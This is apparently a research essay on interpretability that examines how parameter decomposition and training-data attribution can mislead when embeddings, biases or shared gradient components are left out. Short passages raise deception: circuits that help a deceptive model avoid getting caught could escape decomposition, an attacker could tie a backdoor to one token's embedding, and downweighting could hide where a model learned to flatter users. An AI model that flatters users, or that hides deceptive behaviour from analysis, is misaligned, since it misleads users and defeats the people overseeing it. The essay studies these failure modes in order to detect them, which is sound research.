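A row is often harder to interpret when it is used as an input. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction back through the parts. In layer 0, an MLP part takes the vector for "princess" as input and passes a signal to a second part, which is active on women's names and other text about women, among other things. Attention in layer 3 moves the signal to "lost", where another part raises the score of "her". Removing that part changes the model's top prediction to "his".

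The explanation stops at the row for "princess", which presumably already contains the information that princesses are female. That information is mixed with everything else in the row's 768 numbers. A researcher who looks up the row learns which numbers the model starts with, but not which of them represent gender or whether "queen" and "actress" use the same direction.

A next step would be to compare the direction that the layer 0 part reads with every row in the table. If the best matches were mostly words for women, the table would probably store gender along that direction. This comparison would take very little computing, but it would leave out what the layer 0 attention block adds to the vector before the part reads it. Looking for rows similar to "princess" would probably reveal less, since Shravan's search for the nearest neighbours of words such as "run" mostly found spelling variants.

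The lookup argument also covers only the table's use as an embedding. When the model uses the same table as the unembedding, it multiplies the final vector by all 50,277 rows at every position, so a shift shared by many rows can change many predictions together.

It is mathematically possible to split the embedding table into parts that cut across rows. *BaldWhisper* (2025) factorises the shared input and output embeddings of a small speech-recognition model, reducing their rank from 384 to 96 and the number of embedding weights by a factor of four. It then trains the factorised embeddings to imitate the originals. The aim was speed, so the factors are not necessarily interpretable.

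Size may be one reason not to do the same with a language model. Splitting the embedding table into 3,072 parts, as many as each MLP input matrix received, would take about 157 million numbers, compared with 121 million for all the existing parts together. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say whether this influenced their choice.

### When a mechanism depends on an omitted table

An older toy-model experiment shows that a decomposition can find the right parts and still depend on a table outside them. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer attention model on sequences in which a special token appears twice. The model had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance.

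Decomposing the query, key and value matrices recovered the expected two steps. In layer 1, the token after the first special token attends to that special token. In layer 2, the second special token attends to the token that followed the first and copies it. Five of the six matrices needed one part each. The sixth needed 11, probably because it has to keep 128 possible tokens distinct.

The model marks each token's position by adding a learned vector called a *positional encoding*. The single key part in layer 1 makes each token match the encoding of the next position. When Christensen and Smith left the positional encoding out of the query, attention to the first special token fell from 1.0 to 0.0941. The key part has to be compatible with the encodings, so neither alone would explain the first step. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has no learned positional encodings,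 because it marks positions by rotating queries and keys.

Christensen and Smith also looked for the weights that let GPT-2 Small complete "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" with "golf". They found that suppressing certain parts of the first MLP block made the correct sport much less likely, and suggested that the network may store the fact there. But the first MLP block comes soon after the embedding table, so these parts might add the association with golf or read it from the row for "Woods". Suppressing them would have the same effect in either case.

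### What small groups of weights can learn

Training can put much of a network's behaviour into its normalisation weights and biases. In 2020, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos froze the random initial weights of deep image classifiers and trained only the scales and biases of the normalisation layers. The best networks classified 82 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. In 2021, Ben Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg fine-tuned only the biases of the language model BERT, which make up less than 0.1 per cent of its parameters. With small or medium amounts of training data, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

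In a more recent example, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B prefer risky options. Adding a constant vector at one layer has the same effect as adding a bias, so a bias could also encode that behaviour.

These results show that a small group of weights can matter. But in each case the researchers trained only that group, so training could produce the behaviour only by changing those weights. When every weight can change, most of the learning may happen in the attention and MLP matrices.

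Evidence from ordinary training is mixed. In the Phi-2 layer that Tuomi studied, the biases do almost nothing to keep hidden units off. In two OPT models, however, a normalisation bias cancels the mean's effect on the units. An analysis that left out the biases would lose little of what keeps units off in that Phi-2 layer, but it would badly misdescribe the OPT models.

Embedding rows can also cause unintended odd behaviour. Some tokens almost never occur in the training text, so training hardly adjusts their rows. In 2023, people noticed that some of OpenAI's models couldn't repeat the token "SolidGoldMagikarp" and gave evasive or unrelated answers instead. Land and Bartolo reported in 2024 that many other language models have such under-trained tokens. They found candidates partly by examining the embedding weights, which supports the claim that researchers can read the embedding table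 directly. But an unusual row only shows that something may go wrong, and researchers have to run the model to find out what.

An attacker can also deliberately tie a behaviour to the embedding vector of a single token.

For fine-tuned models, researchers can often test directly whether an omitted group of weights holds the new behaviour. If fine-tuning left the embedding table unchanged, as it does when LoRA updates only attention or MLP matrices, the change in behaviour can't be stored there. If the table did change, they can swap the original and fine-tuned tables between the two models. If the new behaviour appears in whichever model has the fine-tuned table, it depends on that table. If it needs both the new table and the new matrices, explaining either one alone won't be enough. The same swap works for biases and normalisation weights.

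### Parts that are always in use

Biases raise a further problem, because the model adds them at every token. In the earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) group all the biases into one component that is always active. They note that one could treat biases as an extra column of each weight matrix and decompose them like other weights, but they left this for later work.

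Even if the decomposition included the biases, it might not separate their different functions. The method distinguishes mechanisms by the tokens at which the model needs them, and two mechanisms that it needs at every token have the same pattern of use. In an online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant said the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token of every prompt used all of them. The attention-key part that helps carry information from "princess" to "lost", for example, is important at almost every token because it belongs to a general mechanism for attending to the previous word.

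Another commenter, replying to the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues, raised the same issue about deception. Circuits that help a model avoid getting caught might be active at few tokens during pretraining but at many more after later training, if the model had become deceptive. Nobody has tested this with parameter decomposition. If it happened, the decomposed matrices would contain the relevant weights and the reconstruction score could be excellent, but the method might combine those weights with other mechanisms that are always active.

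## Training data attribution with only some of the gradient

Omitting weights can also mislead researchers who trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Training data attribution* scores each training document by how much it contributed to a particular output. Most methods calculate this score from gradients, but few use the whole gradient. Some leave out groups of weights, and others downweight the components that many examples' gradients share.

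### One term for each group of weights

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, give the influence score of a training document as

score = qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g.

Here q is the gradient of the model's loss on the output under study (the *query*), and g is the gradient of its loss on the training document. The matrix G measures the curvature of the training loss, and λ is a small number that makes the matrix in brackets invertible. A positive score means training on the document should make the output more likely.

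G has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to invert for a language model. A common approximation called EK-FAC ignores interactions between different weight matrices. The score then becomes a sum over groups of weights:

score = q₁ᵀ(G₁ + λI)⁻¹g₁ + … + qₙᵀ(Gₙ + λI)⁻¹gₙ.

Excluding a parameter group removes its term without changing the others. This is also true of TracIn, a simpler method that ignores curvature and sums gradient dot products.

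Leaving out part of the gradient can reverse the ranking of two training documents. Suppose a model generates the sentence "Velm is in Norway", where Velm is an invented village. Document A mentions Velm in a list of ski trips, while document B describes Norwegian villages without naming Velm.

| Document | Embedding | Attention | MLP | Full score | Score without the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
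| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

B's embedding term is close to zero because a document's gradient reaches only the embedding rows of its own tokens, and B shares no important tokens with the query. (If the model reuses the table as its unembedding, every document has a gradient for every row, so leaving out the table discards more.)

The arithmetic doesn't show which ranking is right, because A's large embedding term may reflect what the model learned from A or only the shared word. To find out, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model, or at least train it a little further on the documents in question.

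The sum also depends on an approximation that ignores curvature between groups of weights. In a real model, the curvature links these groups, so a score from the MLP weights alone estimates the effect the document would have if every other weight were frozen, rather than its effect in ordinary training.

### Which weights researchers score

In 2023, researchers calculated EK-FAC scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using only the MLP weights. They treated attention, embeddings and normalisation as fixed to keep the method simple. They reasoned that MLP weights make up most of a transformer and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but acknowledged that they were probably missing some patterns of influence. On average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers. Scores from the lowest and highest layers tended to be higher for documents with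 similar wording, while those from the middle layers tended to be higher for documents with more abstract similarities, so leaving out layers can change which kind of document ranks highest.

Later methods cover more of the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used the gradients of all the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model except the token embeddings. Going by the model's published dimensions, the embeddings have about 131 million parameters, less than 2 per cent of the total. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, half from attention matrices and half from MLP matrices.

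Recent methods, including Kachler and colleagues', tend to omit the embeddings, which an influential 2022 study had recommended as the best weights to use.

### First layer or last

Before that study, researchers usually saved computation by scoring only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued that this was a poor choice because of *cancellation*. If half the examples push a weight up and the other half push it down, the weight hardly moves, but each example still gets a large score. They measured cancellation as the total size of the updates from individual examples divided by the size of the net change in the weights.

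Bias gradients were especially prone to cancelling out during training. In a small news classifier, 102 biases received slightly more total gradient than the other weights but changed only about a sixth as much. Yeh and colleagues tested the attribution scores by removing the training examples rated as most supportive of a prediction and retraining the model. The removals lowered the model's score for the correct class by 0.036 when the attribution scores included the biases and by 0.065 when they left them out, so excluding parameters improved the analysis in this case.

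They then compared the layers of the same classifier, leaving out the biases throughout. Good scores should produce a large negative number in the fourth column and a large positive one in the fifth.

| Layer scored | Cancellation | Gradient similarity between examples | Effect of removing supporting examples | Effect of removing opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
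| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | not given | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The gradients of different examples are more alike in the later layers, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to "shared logic" in the activations there. The table is good evidence against using only the last layer, but weak evidence for preferring the embeddings to the whole gradient, since those two did about equally well.

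Their larger tests, on BERT and RoBERTa, did not include the middle layers or the whole gradient. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, removing supporting examples chosen by embedding scores lowered BERT's score for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for examples chosen by last-layer scores.

Embedding scores depend on more than the number of shared words, because the gradient passes through all the higher layers before it reaches the embeddings. The gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 when both sentences used it to negate a verb, but −0.05 when one used it in "not only".

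Tokens that occur in every text are also useful. In one test, Yeh and colleagues used embedding scores to search only training comments that shared hardly any words with the query, and still found supporting examples, with an effect of −0.018. When they dropped the start token, the end token and other very common tokens from the score, the effect vanished (0.003). The gradients of these tokens differ from text to text, though a researcher might have discarded the tokens as uninformative because every text has them.

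The embedding table was frozen during training in that test, so it learned nothing from the examples, but its gradients still helped identify the influential ones. A group of weights can therefore be useful for attribution without storing the behaviour, and the success of embedding scores doesn't show that the model stores its knowledge in the embeddings.

### The reply

Vitel and Chhabra argued in 2025 that cancellation is an unreliable way to choose layers. Suppose a mislabelled example has a gradient of 10 for some weight and a correctly labelled one has a gradient of −10. The gradients sum to zero, so the measure of cancellation is infinite. But if the query's gradient for that weight is 1, the examples score 10 and −10, so the weight separates them very well.

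They also measured cancellation in RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. Cancellation was lowest in the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues would expect, but it had little or no relationship with how useful a layer's scores were (correlations between −0.3 and 0.3).

To measure usefulness, they added mislabelled examples to eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They scored the training examples with several influence methods, using the embeddings, one of four groups of attention layers, or the final classification head. Then they removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, with ten random seeds per setting. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which a combination of method and layers beat another combination. DataInf is an influence method with a curvature correction, and Cosine divides the dot product of the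 gradients by their lengths.

| Model | Best method and layers (counting from 0) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | DataInf, 18–23 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | DataInf, 4–7 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Cosine, 7–13; DataInf, 0–6 and 7–13 | not given |
| Mistral 7B | DataInf, 8–15 | 0.71 |

In Mistral, the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra conclude that early and middle attention layers are usually best. The results for Qwen and Mistral fit this conclusion, but in RoBERTa the last attention layers did best. In Llama, removing examples at random also had a win rate of 0.64, and no method beat it, so the ranking of Llama's layers means little.

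The two studies also tested different uses of the scores. Yeh and colleagues looked for the training examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for training examples that harmed performance on a whole task. The embeddings could be the better choice for explaining a prediction about a rare word but work poorly for cleaning a dataset.

Both agree that the last layer does badly, but this result depends on how researchers combine the scores. Vitel and Chhabra normally averaged over validation examples and layers, so a few very large scores could outweigh the rest. They also tried voting, in which each validation example and layer votes for the training examples it scored lowest. Voting moved TracIn on the classification head from twelfth place among the combinations to joint first in Mistral, and from tenth to second in RoBERTa. The last layer evidently contained useful information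 that averaging had hidden. However, voting made the Cosine method worse on Mistral, so it doesn't always help.

The choice of layers matters for safety work. Vitel and Chhabra cite earlier tests in which three influence methods did poorly at detecting harmful training data and backdoors. Those tests averaged scores over all layers, which may partly explain the failures. Researchers can check their choice of layers by planting examples they know to be harmful and counting how many get a low score. With averaging, the share of planted noise a method caught correlated at 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining.

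### Learning how much each group should count

Instead of choosing layers, researchers can give each group of weights a multiplier. A multiplier of zero leaves the group out, and equal multipliers reproduce the ordinary sum. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn these multipliers without knowing which training examples were truly influential. They take the k examples that currently score highest, and adjust the multipliers to maximise

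(average score of the top k)/(length of the vector of all scores).

They repeat this with an updated top k at each step. It usually takes less than a minute because the terms for each group only need to be calculated once.

They evaluated the result with the *linear datamodeling score*, which is the correlation between a model's actual results after retraining on random subsets of the data and the results that the influence scores predict. For GPT-2 Small, the learned multipliers raised this correlation from 0.063 to 0.092 for TracIn and from 0.151 to 0.183 for EK-FAC. The gains are consistent, but the influence scores still predict only a small part of what happens after retraining.

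A test on images shows that the best multipliers depend on the question. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pictures that each illustrated a subject, a style or a background. They then generated pictures combining all three and checked how many of the top ten training images matched each element.

| Multipliers learned for | Subject | Style | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
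| Subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

When every part of the gradient had the same multiplier, attribution mostly found training images with the right style. The whole gradient would have misled anyone who wanted to know where the subject came from, so including every weight isn't a neutral choice either.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that learned multipliers inherit some of the bias of the original scores, since those scores determine the first top k. The objective also treats whatever the training examples share as noise. Suppose one group of weights gives all 232,585 training sequences used for GPT-2 a score of 1, while another gives 1 to ten sequences and 0 to the rest. With k = 10, the objective is about 0.002 for the first group and 0.32 for the second. If a behaviour came from small contributions by nearly every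 document, this method would therefore lower the multipliers on the weights that recorded those contributions.

### Dividing by the gradient's length

Long documents tend to have large gradients, so they can rank near the top for many queries without being relevant. Dividing each gradient by its norm prevents this. Chang and colleagues tested this normalization on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, trained the model for one step on each of the top ten, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

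| How the sentences were ranked | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the gradients | 11.4% | 0.35% |
| Divided by gradient length | 35.8% | 0.65% |
| Also corrected for curvature and the typical size of each weight's gradient | 40.6% | 0.87% |
| Also turning down what the queries share | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41% |

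Dividing by length produced the largest gain. It mattered even more in a search of the full training set of 365 million passages, where it raised the share of facts with a supporting passage from 1.5 to 39.3 per cent.

Dividing by gradient length also changes what is measured. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and two documents have gradients (6, 8) and (1, 0). By the dot product, the first document has six times as much influence. After division by length, it scores 0.6 and the second scores 1, because the first mostly affects other things. Length should therefore be kept when looking for the documents that changed the model most, but not when looking for those that affected this output in particular. In principle the two rankings could differ a lot, so it is reassuring that the sentences found after dividing by length also had a larger measured effect.

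Dividing each gradient by its length means that leaving out a group of weights also rescales the remaining terms. If a document's gradient has length 12 in the embeddings and 5 in all the other weights, its total length is 13. Leaving out the embeddings reduces the divisor from 13 to 5, which makes the remaining terms 2.6 times larger. This factor differs between documents, so the ranking can change even if every embedding term is zero.

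### Turning down what the queries share

The curvature correction already gives some shared components less weight, because directions in which many training gradients are large tend to have high curvature, and the inverse of G shrinks gradients along those directions. When Wang and colleagues instead kept only the high-curvature directions in two small image classifiers, the scores predicted the results of retraining less well. So compressing gradients to their largest shared components can discard much of what distinguishes one training example from another.

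Stopping the calculation early has a similar effect. An iterative method that takes J steps of size α to apply the inverse adds about 1/(αJ) to the curvature of every direction. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this adds 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 50 is hardly affected, but one with a curvature of 0.01 loses about nine tenths of its weight.

Chang and colleagues found that the ordinary correction wasn't enough. Many of the top documents merely resembled the template of the question, whatever the fact. They therefore replaced the curvature matrix with a mixture,

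R = λR_queries + (1 − λ)R_training,

where each matrix records how large the gradients of that set are in every direction, and λ is now the share given to the queries. Multiplying the gradients by R^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which the queries' gradients are large. They chose λ so that this turned down about 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

This step raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 40.6 to 49.6 per cent, but it raised the measured effect on the answer only from 0.87 to 0.90 per cent. It helped much more with finding sentences that state a fact than with finding sentences that influence the model. Chang and colleagues had thought the measured effect might fall, because documents that teach the template could also make the answer more likely. They take the slight rise as a sign that the step removes noise.

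They also admit that the choice of what to reduce is "somewhat subjective". Researchers can define the shared component using any set of examples that represents what they consider irrelevant, not only the queries.

### When the shared part is the behaviour

The template shared by factual questions is a nuisance, but in other cases the shared component may be what the researcher needs, as with halo in performance ratings. If the queries are 200 conversations on different subjects in which the model flatters the user, the shared component includes the flattery, and downweighting that component could hide the documents from which the model learned to flatter.

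A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each query's gradient has a component of 3 along a direction for flattery and 1 along a direction for its own subject, and that training gradients have a mean squared size of 1 in every direction. Averaged over the 200 queries, the squared size of the query gradients is 9 along the flattery direction and 1/200 along each subject's direction. With λ = 0.9, R is 8.2 for flattery and 0.1045 for each subject. Dividing each component by the square root of its R reduces the flattery component from 3 to 1.05 and increases the subject component from 1 to 3.09.

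| Training document | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches flattery in general | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Discusses the subject of this query | 0.32 | 0.95 |

(The scores are cosines, for documents whose gradients lie entirely along one of the two directions.)

Chang and colleagues evaluated the correction only on factual questions, so their results don't show how it would affect a general disposition such as flattery. Neither Vitel and Chhabra nor Li and colleagues tested this.

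The closest evidence comes from a study of grammar that deliberately keeps the shared component. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which training sentences teach a language model rules such as subject–verb agreement. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they averaged the gradients over several hundred sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common and mostly cancels what is specific to each. In the flattery example, averaging over 200 queries would keep the flattery component at 3 but shrink the subject-specific component from 1 to about 0.07.

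Dai and colleagues also divided by the length of each training gradient. They set aside sentences that directly exhibited the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the data), and retrained the model. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell more than after removing a similar random set, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on others by only 0.3. The average gradient therefore contained more than a general tendency to predict text well.

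This is good evidence that a component shared by all the queries can identify influential training data. However, the models had only 67 million parameters, and a grammatical rule is much narrower than a disposition to flatter. Dai and colleagues also note that their test sentences came from templates, so for rules the models had barely learned, the removals may have affected preferences tied to those templates.

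The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, so subtracting one sentence's score from the other's cancels most of the effect of their shared wording and keeps the contrast in grammar. A similar subtraction could separate a behaviour from its template. For flattery, a researcher could subtract the gradient for a plain answer from the gradient for a flattering answer to the same question, then average the differences over many questions. Each difference would contain little of the question or the chat format, and the average would keep the flattery. Ye and colleagues did something similar with activations when they subtracted those for a matched prompt without the instructions.

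A direct test would rank the training documents for a disposition such as flattery twice, first with the gradient component that the queries share down-weighted and then without down-weighting it. It would then retrain one model without the top documents from the first list and another without those from the second. If down-weighting hides the disposition, removing the documents on the first list should reduce flattery on subjects outside the queries less than removing those on the second.
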